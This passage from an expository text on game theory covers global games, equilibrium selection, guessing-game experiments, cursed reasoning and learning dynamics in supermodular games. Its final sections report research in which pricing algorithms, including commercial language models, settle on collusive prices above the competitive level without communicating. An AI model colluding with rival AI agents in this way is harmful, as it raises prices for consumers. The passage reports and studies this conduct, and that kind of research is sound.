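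Their proof compares the smallest and largest surviving profiles. With a uniform prior, we can shift the largest profile towards higher signals just until it is nowhere above the smallest. At some signal, a player then switches between the same two actions in the smallest profile and the shifted one. Beliefs about the gap between players' signals are the same at every signal, so at this switch the player expects opponents' actions in the smallest profile to be at least as high as at the matching switch in the original largest profile. The player also expects θ to be higher by the amount of the shift. If the shift were positive, the player would have switched at a lower signal in the smallest profile. The shift must therefore be zero, so the two profiles coincide.

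If the traders with efforts 0, 1 and 2 also receive a small reward for effort, the payoff becomes 0.1x + 2xy − x². When payoffs are known, the three matching profiles are still equilibria. *Characterising Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Basteck, Daniëls and Heinemann, 2013) gives a method for finding which one the global game selects, by splitting the game into smaller ones. If only efforts 0 and 1 are available, moving up gains 0.1 on average against a partner equally likely to choose either, and the same is true if only efforts 1 and 2 are available. Both smaller games select the higher effort, so the full game selects effort 2.

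Basteck and colleagues also prove that the equilibrium selected at a given θ depends only on the payoffs there and the distribution of errors, not on the prior or on which economic variable the analyst treats as uncertain.

### When the noise decides

The distribution of errors can still affect which equilibrium is selected. With two players and two actions, the threshold depends only on two probabilities adding up to 1. With more actions, a player at a threshold must also consider how likely the opponent is to choose each one, which can depend on the shape of the distribution. Basteck and colleagues list the supermodular games in which the numbers of players and actions alone determine whether the distribution has this effect.

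| Type of game | Selection never depends on the noise | Selection can depend on the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | Any number of players with two actions; two players with three | Two players with four actions; three players with three |
| Asymmetric | Two players, at least one of whom has two actions | Two players with three actions each; three players with two each |

Morris and Shin give the example of a currency crisis with one large trader and many small ones. The selected equilibrium depends on whether the large trader's information is better or worse than the small traders'. Such games still have a unique outcome, but an analyst can't predict it from payoffs alone.

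### Separate errors about every payoff

Frankel, Morris and Pauzner let one number, θ, move all payoffs in favour of higher actions. If players instead observe every entry in the payoff table with error, uniqueness can fail. *Low-Rank Payoffs and Limit Uniqueness in Global Games* (Golden, 2026) builds on Veiel's theorem that, in two-player supermodular games with single-peaked payoffs, uniqueness in the limit fails exactly when the game has a certain kind of better response cycle. In such a cycle, players take turns switching to actions that give them higher payoffs and eventually return to where they started.

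Golden proves that a supermodular game has no such cycles if each player's payoff is a product f(x)g(y), where x is the player's own action and y is the opponent's. Such payoffs have rank one, because every row of the payoff table is a multiple of the same row. Supermodularity lets us write both factors as increasing functions. A player gains by raising x when g(y) is positive and by lowering x when g(y) is negative. Once both players move in the same direction, they keep doing so and never return to an earlier profile. If they move in opposite directions, they either continue that way or start moving together, so they cannot complete a cycle either.

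The investment game has rank one, with f equal to 0 or 1 and g equal to θ − 1 or θ. The theorem covers any number of actions, but it adds less for larger games than this suggests. The opponent affects only the sign and size of g, so a player with rank-one payoffs always has a best response at the top or bottom of the range. The traders' payoff 2xy − x², which makes effort 1 the best response to effort 1, has rank two. The theorem does not cover it, although it has no cycles.

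Golden gives a rank-two game with three actions per player and a cycle of six moves, and shows that no two-player supermodular game has a shorter cycle. Games close to a rank-one game also have no cycles, provided no player in the rank-one game is ever indifferent between two actions. A game is close enough if every payoff differs from the rank-one game's by less than half the smallest gain or loss from changing one action. The results about cycles are unconditional, but deriving a unique equilibrium from them relies on Veiel's theorem, which was in an unpublished working paper when Golden wrote.

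### Public information

Critics object that people often share information as well as having their own. Suppose everyone sees a public forecast y, and θ is normally distributed around it with standard deviation τ. Morris and Shin show that a single strategy survives if

(σ²/τ⁴) · (σ² + τ²)/(σ² + 2τ²) ≤ 2π,

and that the game has several equilibria for some forecasts otherwise. If τ is 0.1, σ must be below about 0.034. Halving τ means that σ must fall to about a quarter of its previous limit.

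When σ and τ are both 0.1 and the forecast is 0.5, almost all the original multiplicity returns. In one equilibrium players invest when they expect θ to be above roughly 0, in another when they expect it to be above 0.5, and in a third only when they expect it to be above roughly 1. A player who expects θ to be 0.2 has probably seen an unusually low signal, so they expect the other player's signal to be higher. A player at such a threshold therefore no longer considers the other equally likely to be above or below it.

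Even when the equilibrium is unique, a forecast can influence players more than its information about θ justifies, because it also indicates what the other player is likely to do. With σ at 0.1 and τ at 0.2, players invest if their estimate of θ is above 0.27 when the forecast is 0.6, but it must be above 0.73 when the forecast is 0.4. A player whose estimate is 0.5 after considering both sources would therefore invest in the first case but not in the second.

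Sufficiently precise private signals can restore uniqueness in global games, but in markets they can also make public information more precise, because prices combine traders' signals. Morris and Shin (2007), in the slides *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, acknowledge several papers in which such prices restore multiplicity. Information about what others are doing can have the same effect even when it is private. Kuhle and Grafenhofer (2019), in *Observing Actions in Bayesian Games*, find that players can coordinate on several equilibria if they observe one another's actions precisely, but only on one if they observe them poorly.

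### Other small changes in beliefs

A more general objection is that private noise is only one of many ways to relax common knowledge. *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2007) illustrates this with Rubinstein's e-mail game, using the same payoffs as the investment game. Suppose θ is either −0.4 or 0.4, with equal probability, and only player 1 sees it. If θ is 0.4, player 1's computer sends a message to player 2's. The computers then confirm each message they receive, but each message is lost with probability 1/2, and the exchange ends when one is lost.

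If θ is −0.4, player 1 does not invest. If player 2 receives no message, there is a 2/3 chance that θ is −0.4, so player 2 does not invest either. If θ is 0.4 and player 1 gets no confirmation, there is a 2/3 chance that the first message was lost and player 2 will not invest. Player 1's expected payoff from investing is then at most 0.4 − 2/3, which is negative, so player 1 does not invest. The same argument applies after any number of messages, so neither player ever invests.

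If θ can be 1.2 instead of −0.4, the argument reverses. Player 1 invests when θ is 1.2, and player 2 invests after receiving no message. If θ is 0.4 and player 1 gets no confirmation, there is at least a 2/3 chance that player 2 invests, so player 1's expected payoff from investing is at least 0.4 − 1/3, which is positive. Both players always invest, even though investing is not risk dominant at 0.4. After many messages, players in both versions know that θ is 0.4, know that the other knows it, and so on for many levels, yet they invest in this version and not in the other.

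Weinstein and Yildiz prove that private information can leave a player with only one rationalizable action in any game with finitely many players and actions, if every action is strictly dominant for some possible payoffs. For any rationalizable action of a player in a model with finitely many states and types, there are beliefs arbitrarily close to that player's, at any finite number of levels, that make this action the only rationalizable one. It remains the only one after further small changes in beliefs. Their theorem supports the idea that multiplicity is fragile, but it also implies that a slightly different model could have selected any of the original rationalizable actions.

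One reply is to restrict which models count as close. Weinstein and Yildiz note that Kajii and Morris require the original payoffs to have a prior probability close to 1, whereas in the second e-mail game the prior probability that θ was 0.4 was only 1/2. Under that requirement, some nearby models select not investing when θ is 0.4, but none selects investing. Weinstein and Yildiz respond that in many real situations players never shared a prior at an earlier stage, so only their current beliefs matter.

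Another reply, from Penta (2013) in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, is that assuming every action could be dominant is often too demanding, because it relaxes all common knowledge about payoffs, including facts that players may reasonably take for granted. But Penta also generalises the theorem to settings without this assumption, so dropping it does not necessarily remove the problem.

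*Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* (Morris, Shin and Yildiz, 2016) defends the selection without relying on a particular kind of noise. A player's rank belief is the probability they assign to their own payoff parameter being higher than their opponent's. If the players are approximately commonly certain of these rank beliefs, each has only one rationalizable action. In the investment game, small private errors bring the rank beliefs close to 1/2, which leads to the risk-dominant choice. In the e-mail game, every player who is uncertain about the other's messages puts probability 2/3 on the other being one step closer to the start. At θ = 0.4, a player needs only a 60 percent chance that the other invests, so a probability of 2/3 is enough to overturn risk dominance.

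## Do people and learning algorithms play what survives?

Players can reach the surviving strategies by reasoning through the elimination before they play, or by playing repeatedly and dropping strategies that do badly. According to Milgrom and Roberts, strangers who play a game without precedent can only reason about one another, while newcomers to a long-established market can look at what earlier participants did. Most real games have imperfect precedents, so players combine reasoning with observation.

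### How many rounds people reason through

Each round of elimination after the first requires another layer of belief in the other players' rationality. In the logit duopoly with prices capped at 5, ruling out a price of 2.2 takes five rounds, so a firm needs four layers of belief on top of its own rationality. If the firm doubts any layer, 2.2 may be a sensible price.

Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, measured how many rounds of iterated dominance people carry out. Groups of 15 to 18 people each chose a number from 0 to 100, and the person closest to p times the group's average won 20 German marks, about $13. With p = 2/3, the target can't exceed 67, so a rational player has no reason to guess higher. If everyone knows this, nobody has a reason to guess above 44, then 30, and so on. Only 0 survives every round of elimination, and everyone guessing 0 is the only equilibrium.

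The game is not supermodular, because a player who loses gets nothing, however far the guess is from the target. Any two losing guesses therefore give the same payoff, so dominance is only weak. But the best guess still rises with the others' guesses, and a payoff of −(x − pm)², where x is a player's guess and m is the others' average, would make the game supermodular with almost the same best responses.

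Nagel proposed that people start from 50, the average of a random guess, and work out a few successive best responses. Elimination starts from 100, so it gives different numbers.

| Steps or rounds, with p = 2/3 | Highest number left by elimination | Best responses starting from 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 1 | 67 | 33 |
| 2 | 44 | 22 |
| 3 | 30 | 15 |

In the first round of play, the average guess was 37 in the groups with p = 2/3 and 27 in those with p = 1/2. Nobody in either set of groups guessed 0. Almost half the guesses were close to one or two steps from 50, and at most 10 percent reflected three or more steps. The guesses with p = 2/3 did not cluster around the numbers in the elimination column. (With p = 1/2, both columns contain the same numbers one row apart, so those groups can't distinguish the two ways of reasoning.)

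A person who guessed 0 would have lost despite reasoning correctly about the game. Given the others' guesses, the best guess was about 25 with p = 2/3 and 13.5 with p = 1/2, about two steps from 50 in both cases. So people who take few steps may be able to reason further but expect others to stop early, and in these groups that expectation was right.

Each group played four rounds and saw all the guesses after each one. With p = 1/2, the medians in the three groups fell from between 14 and 30 in the first round to 2 or less in the fourth, although only three of the 48 players had guessed 0 by then. With p = 2/3, the medians fell from about 30 to between 3 and 10.

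Guesses fell because players started from a lower number each round, not because they reasoned more deeply. In every later round, the most common guess was still about two steps away from the starting point, which was now the previous round's average instead of 50. Nagel found that a simpler rule described individual players better. People whose last guess had been above the target cut further below the latest average, and people who had guessed below the target cut less. About 73 percent of the adjustments followed this rule.

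In the groups with p = 4/3, no number was dominated, and everyone choosing 0 and everyone choosing 100 were both equilibria. Guesses in these groups rose instead, and by the fourth round 68 percent of the players chose 100. Feedback from earlier rounds therefore moved groups towards an equilibrium whether or not eliminating dominated numbers could have led them there.

Other experiments also found short chains of reasoning. Nagel reports that Stahl and Wilson studied several games that people played only once, and found that some players took one or two steps while others chose an equilibrium strategy. Weak dominance isn't the whole reason people miss the predicted outcome, because Sefton and Yavaş tested a game in 1996 whose only solution required many rounds of strict dominance, and that solution was not the most common outcome. These findings are a problem for predictions that depend on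 long chains of reasoning, such as those for global games with very precise signals.

### Players who miss what others' actions reveal

People can also go through every round and still reach a different answer if they make the same mistake each time. For example, bidders for an oil tract often forget that they will win only if everyone else's estimate was lower, so they pay too much, a problem known as the winner's curse. *Cursed Rationalizability* (Cohen and Li, 2026) studies "cursed" players, who predict what others will do but neglect what those actions reveal about the state of the world.

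In one of their examples, the state is good with probability 3/4 and bad otherwise. Player 1 sees the state and participates only if it is good. Player 2 doesn't see it and must decide whether to enter. Staying out pays 0, and entering pays:

| | Good state | Bad state |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 participates | 1 | 1 |
| Player 1 stays away | −1 | −5 |

Player 1 stays away only in the bad state, so player 2's expected payoff from entering is 3/4 · 1 − 1/4 · 5 = −1/2, and player 2 should stay out. A cursed player 2 also expects player 1 to stay away a quarter of the time, but treats this as unrelated to the state. This player therefore expects entering alone to lose only 2, the average over both states, and enters because the expected payoff seems to be 3/4 · 1 − 1/4 · 2 = 1/4.

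Both versions of player 2 eliminate the same choices for player 1. More rounds of reasoning will not correct the cursed player's mistake, because it lies in how player 2 evaluates entry, not in what player 2 expects of player 1. In the guessing game, by contrast, players who took more steps of reasoning came closer to equilibrium.

Cohen and Li show that a cursed player reasons correctly about the wrong game, in which each payoff is replaced by its average over the states, given the player's own information. Averaging preserves supermodularity and increasing differences, so if the original payoffs have these properties in every state, the averaged game is supermodular and the argument with the floor and the ceiling applies to it. For any private information a player may have, there is a smallest and a largest action that survive. The smallest actions form an equilibrium among cursed players,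 and so do the largest. If there is only one such equilibrium, only the actions it prescribes survive.

The same result holds for players who are only partly cursed. The theory's structural results therefore still hold under this bias, but its predictions can change completely. In the entry game, which is supermodular, elimination leaves only "stay out" for a player 2 who makes the right inference and only "enter" for a cursed player 2.

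The bias is common in laboratory experiments. Cohen and Li cite a study in which managers of construction firms, who bid for contracts for a living, suffered from the winner's curse as badly as students did. The bias tends to fade with enough experience, which is one reason to want a theory that does not assume equilibrium. However, cursed equilibrium and cursed elimination fit the experiments that Cohen and Li analyse equally well, so we can't tell from them which one describes the players.

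### Why learning leads between the extreme equilibria

Players who learn from experience don't need to believe anything about one another's rationality. Milgrom and Roberts describe a broad class of learning processes, which they call adaptive dynamics. A process belongs to this class if, for any date T, there is a later date from which every player's choice lies between the lowest and highest strategies that are undominated when each opponent stays within the range of strategies they have used since T.

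The condition is weak because it uses the range of each player's past choices instead of the exact combinations that occurred. Suppose a firm's two rivals charged 2 and 5 respectively on some days, and 3 and 4 on others. The firm may respond to any prices from 2 to 3 for the first rival and 4 to 5 for the second, including 3 and 5, a pair it has never seen. It may also take any amount of time to forget old prices, provided it eventually does.

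Theorem 8 states that in a supermodular game, all such play ends up between the smallest and the largest equilibrium. The proof follows the rounds of elimination, with dates in place of layers of belief:

1. At the start, every choice lies between the lowest profile a₀ and the highest profile c₀.
2. Suppose that from date Tₖ on, every choice lies between the floor aₖ and the ceiling cₖ. By the condition, there is a later date Tₖ₊₁ after which all choices are between the lowest and highest undominated responses to play since Tₖ.
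3. By the dominance lemma, those responses are no lower than the smallest best responses to aₖ and no higher than the largest best responses to cₖ. These are the next floor aₖ₊₁ and the next ceiling cₖ₊₁.

The floors and ceilings converge to the lowest and highest equilibria, so play converges to the range bounded by them. In a game with finitely many strategies, play eventually stays in that range. If there is only one equilibrium, as in the logit duopoly, play converges to it from any starting point.

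The theorem covers players who best respond to the last round, who best respond to the average of all past rounds (fictitious play), or who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Such rules can fail in other games. For example, Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that fictitious play can cycle forever in a two-player game with finitely many strategies.

How quickly play converges depends on the learning rule. In the game with efforts from 0 to 4, where the best response to y is 1 + y/2, suppose both players start at 4. If they respond to the last round, each new choice equals the highest effort that survives another round of elimination, and after ten responses they are within 0.002 of the equilibrium at 2. If they respond to the average of all past rounds, their next three choices are 3, 2.75 and 2.63, and after 100 rounds they still choose about 2.11.

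If there are several equilibria, play need not settle on any of them. Suppose the two traders whose best response is to match each other's effort start at 0 and 2. If each matches the other's last effort, they swap efforts every round and never choose the same one. Their choices stay between the extreme equilibria, as the theorem requires, but here those equilibria are the lowest and highest efforts available.

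Players who keep trying strategies at random violate the condition, but Milgrom and Roberts note that the theorem can still apply on the dates when nobody is experimenting. It can also apply to players who repeat whatever has worked best on average, even if they don't know their opponents' payoffs or how many opponents they have.

Evolution can eliminate strategies without anyone learning. Suppose that in a large population, a strategy's share grows faster when its payoff is higher. Viossat (2018), in *Deterministic monotone dynamics and dominated strategies*, surveys when this eliminates dominated strategies. If one pure strategy strictly dominates another, its growth rate is always higher by at least some fixed amount. So if both are present at the start, the ratio of the dominated strategy's share to the dominating strategy's share shrinks to zero.

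A strategy can survive if it is dominated only by a mixture of other strategies. In the earlier example, one strategy yields 10 or 0 depending on the opponent's action, another yields 0 or 10, and a third always yields 4. If growth equals the square root of the payoff and opponents spend half their time on each action, the third strategy grows fastest on average and takes over, even though a coin toss between the other two dominates it. This does not affect the bounds for supermodular games, because those bounds rely only on dominance by pure strategies.

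### Does complementarity help groups converge?

Theorem 8 covers many ways of learning, but people may learn in a way it doesn't cover. Chen and Gazzale (2004) tested this in *When Does Learning in Games Generate Convergence to Nash Equilibria?* by changing how complementary a game was without changing its equilibrium.

In their game, player 1 runs a business whose output harms player 2. Both players name a price from 0 to 40, and player 1 then chooses output. Player 1 pays player 2's price as a tax on each unit of output, and player 2 receives player 1's price as compensation for each unit. Each player also pays a penalty proportional to the squared difference between the prices. In the only equilibrium that takes player 1's choice of output into account, both name a price of 16 and output is at the efficient level.

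Player 1's best response is always to match player 2's price. With the experiment's numbers, player 2's best response to a price of p is (960 + (β − 20)p)/(β + 40), where β is the penalty rate that player 2 faces. This rises with p only if β is above 20. The game is supermodular when β is at least 20.

| Player 2's penalty rate β | Best response to 0 | Best response to 16 | Best response to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
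| 0 | 24 | 16 | 4 |
| 18 | 16.6 | 16 | 15.2 |
| 20 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 40 | 12 | 16 | 22 |

Each session had 12 people, who played 60 rounds. The experimenters rematched them at random after every round, so they had little chance to build up cooperation with a particular partner. Groups at rates of 18, 20 and 40 converged to equilibrium significantly better than groups at 0. But rates of 18 and 20 did not differ significantly, and raising the rate to 40 did not significantly improve convergence either. When Chen and Gazzale simulated longer play with a learning model fitted to the data, most of these results persisted and some became more pronounced.

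The table suggests why nothing special happened at the threshold. At a rate of 18, player 2's best response is falling, but it never moves far from 16, so a small violation of complementarity hardly changes the incentives. Convergence was poor at a rate of 0, even though players who best responded to the last round would reach 16 there too, so stability under one learning rule did not ensure that people would converge. Supermodularity guarantees convergence under many rules, which is more useful when nobody knows which rule people follow.

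Chen and Gazzale also discuss an earlier experiment in which Cox and Walker had pairs of people play a Cournot duopoly, which is supermodular when one firm's quantities are ordered in reverse. When the game was dominance solvable, the players reached its equilibrium after a few rounds. When it had three equilibria, they played neither the unstable one in the middle nor the two at the edges. Complementarity seems to help players learn an equilibrium most when the game also has only one.

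### Pricing algorithms that drop what does badly

Many sellers now leave pricing to software, and the logit duopoly has become a standard test of what that software learns. In 2020, Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello had two Q-learning algorithms, which estimate the long-run value of each action by trial and error, set prices in it. The algorithms could not communicate and were not told to cooperate, yet they usually settled on prices well above the equilibrium. They earned about 70 percent of the extra profit a monopolist would make. In 2024, Fish and colleagues found similar behaviour in commercial language models.

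Theorem 8 might seem to rule this out, since the game has a single equilibrium. In *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, Nisan and Zerah (2026) set out to explain which algorithms collude. They used the 2020 study's market, where customers may also buy nothing. Each unit costs 1 to make, the equilibrium price is about 1.47, and a monopolist would charge about 1.92.

They first simulated two classic algorithms with 15 possible prices and a million rounds. Multiplicative weights gives each price a weight that grows faster the more profit that price would have earned, then picks a price at random in proportion to the weights. Follow the perturbed leader adds random noise to each price's past total profit and picks the price with the highest result. Both algorithms converged to the competitive price.

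Nisan and Zerah trace this result to a property they call domination avoidance. An action is empirically dominated at a given date if some single alternative would have done strictly better in all but a small fraction δ of the rounds so far. An algorithm is domination-avoiding if, for any tolerance ε > 0, there is a δ such that in the long run it plays empirically dominated actions in at most a share ε of rounds, whatever its opponents do.

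Domination avoidance is a weaker requirement than those in earlier definitions. "Mean-based" algorithms must drop any action whose average payoff falls clearly below another's. If one action always yields 4 and another yields 10 in half the rounds and 0 in the rest, a mean-based algorithm must drop the first, but a domination-avoiding one may keep it because that action did better half the time. The weaker requirement includes fictitious play, all mean-based algorithms, and versions of multiplicative weights that learn more slowly over time and so are not mean-based.

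Nisan and Zerah prove that if every player in a finite game uses a domination-avoiding algorithm, the share of rounds in which anyone plays an iteratively dominated action falls to zero. The argument is easiest to follow in the version of the logit duopoly with no costs and prices up to 5:

- A price of 3.93 earns more than any higher price in every round, whatever the rival charges. Both algorithms therefore almost stop charging more than 3.93.
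- Once rivals rarely charge more than 3.93, a price of 3.16 earns more than any higher price in almost every round. The algorithms then almost stop charging more than 3.16.
- The same thing happens at each later ceiling, and in the other direction for low prices.

The players in this process do not reason about each other. The later steps need the small fraction δ in the definition because rivals may still occasionally charge an abandoned price. The theorem does not require the game to be supermodular, but it is informative only if elimination leaves few actions.

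Suppose prices in the logit duopoly form a grid with gaps of at most g, and the equilibrium price of the continuous game lies within the grid's range. Nisan and Zerah show that only prices within 2g of that equilibrium survive iterated elimination. When the highest remaining price is more than 2g above the equilibrium, it always earns less than the next one down. Likewise, when the lowest is more than 2g below, it always earns less than the next one up. With no costs, the equilibrium price is 2, so if prices come in steps of 0.1, two domination-avoiding sellers would end up charging between 1.8 and 2.2 in almost every round.

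### Why low regret is not enough

Both algorithms in the simulations also minimise external regret: in the long run, they earn on average at least as much as the best single price would have earned against the same rival prices. This property alone does not explain the competitive outcome, because Nisan and Zerah prove that it permits arbitrarily high prices.

In their construction, both sellers switch between the same two prices at the same time. For example, suppose there are no costs and both charge 3 in ten rounds out of eleven and 30 in the other. Each earns 1.5 when both charge 3 and 15 when both charge 30, for an average of 2.73. The best fixed price against this pattern is 26.75. A seller charging it would earn almost nothing when the other charges 3 and 25.75 when the other charges 30, for an average of 2.34, so neither seller regrets not having used a fixed price.

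Yet 26.75 would have beaten 30 in every round. A domination-avoiding algorithm would stop charging 30, and the arrangement would collapse. An algorithm that minimises internal regret would also stop charging 30. Internal regret measures how much more the seller would have earned by replacing one price with another whenever it used the first. Nisan and Zerah show that all algorithms with this stronger property are domination-avoiding.

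Low external regret therefore allows collusion without making it likely. The sellers in the construction have to coordinate on when to charge 30, and the standard algorithms never coordinated like this in the simulations.

### Sellers that look ahead

The Q-learning algorithms based each price on both sellers' previous prices, but this memory does not explain their high prices. Nisan and Zerah prove that an algorithm is still domination-avoiding if it runs a separate domination-avoiding learner for each of finitely many situations, such as each pair of previous prices.

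Their explanation is that Q-learning values an action by its immediate profit plus expected future profit. A Q-learning algorithm can therefore learn to avoid a price cut that earns more now but leads to a price war. A domination-avoiding algorithm can't do this, because it must drop any price that repeatedly earns less than another in the current round, regardless of later profits.

In the logit duopoly, firms need little foresight to keep prices above the equilibrium. Suppose that two firms with no costs both charge 4, and that if either undercuts, both will charge the equilibrium price of 2 from the next round on. At 4, each firm earns 2 per round. The best price cut, to 3.21, raises a firm's profit to 2.21 for one round, but afterwards it earns only 1 per round. If the firm values profit one round later at a fraction w of profit now, the cut gains 0.21 today and loses future profit worth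 w + w² + w³ + …, or w/(1 − w), today. Keeping the price at 4 is better whenever w is above about 0.17.

With prices capped at 5, the first round of elimination removes 4, because 3.93 earns more in the one-shot game whatever the rival charges. This shows that charging 4 is a mistake only if today's price doesn't affect the rival's later prices. If it does, the firms are playing a repeated game, where a strategy is a plan for responding to past prices, and the plan to charge 4 until someone undercuts is not dominated.

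This also explains why high prices don't contradict Theorem 8. Players who keep choosing a price that is dominated against all their rivals' recent prices violate the theorem's adaptive-dynamics condition. The theorem applies to people and programs that respond to past play, not to those that choose prices to influence future play.

Nisan and Zerah do not prove that algorithms with foresight will collude, and leave the conditions for collusion as an open question. Their guarantee also requires both sellers to be domination-avoiding. They cite work in which high prices arise even though one of the two sellers minimises regret.

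Language models may make foresight more common in practice. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that Q-learning often needs long training and that competitors may exploit it, which limits its use in real markets. Language models avoid these problems and can work from instructions in ordinary language. They can also account for a rival's likely reaction without first going through a price war.

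Researchers have since studied whether such collusion survives when sellers differ. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) notes that most experiments use identical or nearly identical competing agents, while real firms use different models, instructions and data. It develops a repeated pricing model in which agents differ and see their own prices, sales and profits but not the demand function. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) also studies markets where different language models compete. Differences in patience can matter too, as in the example with a price of 4. A firm that values the next round at only 10 percent of the current one gains 0.21 by undercutting and loses only 0.11, so it cuts its price however patient its rival is.
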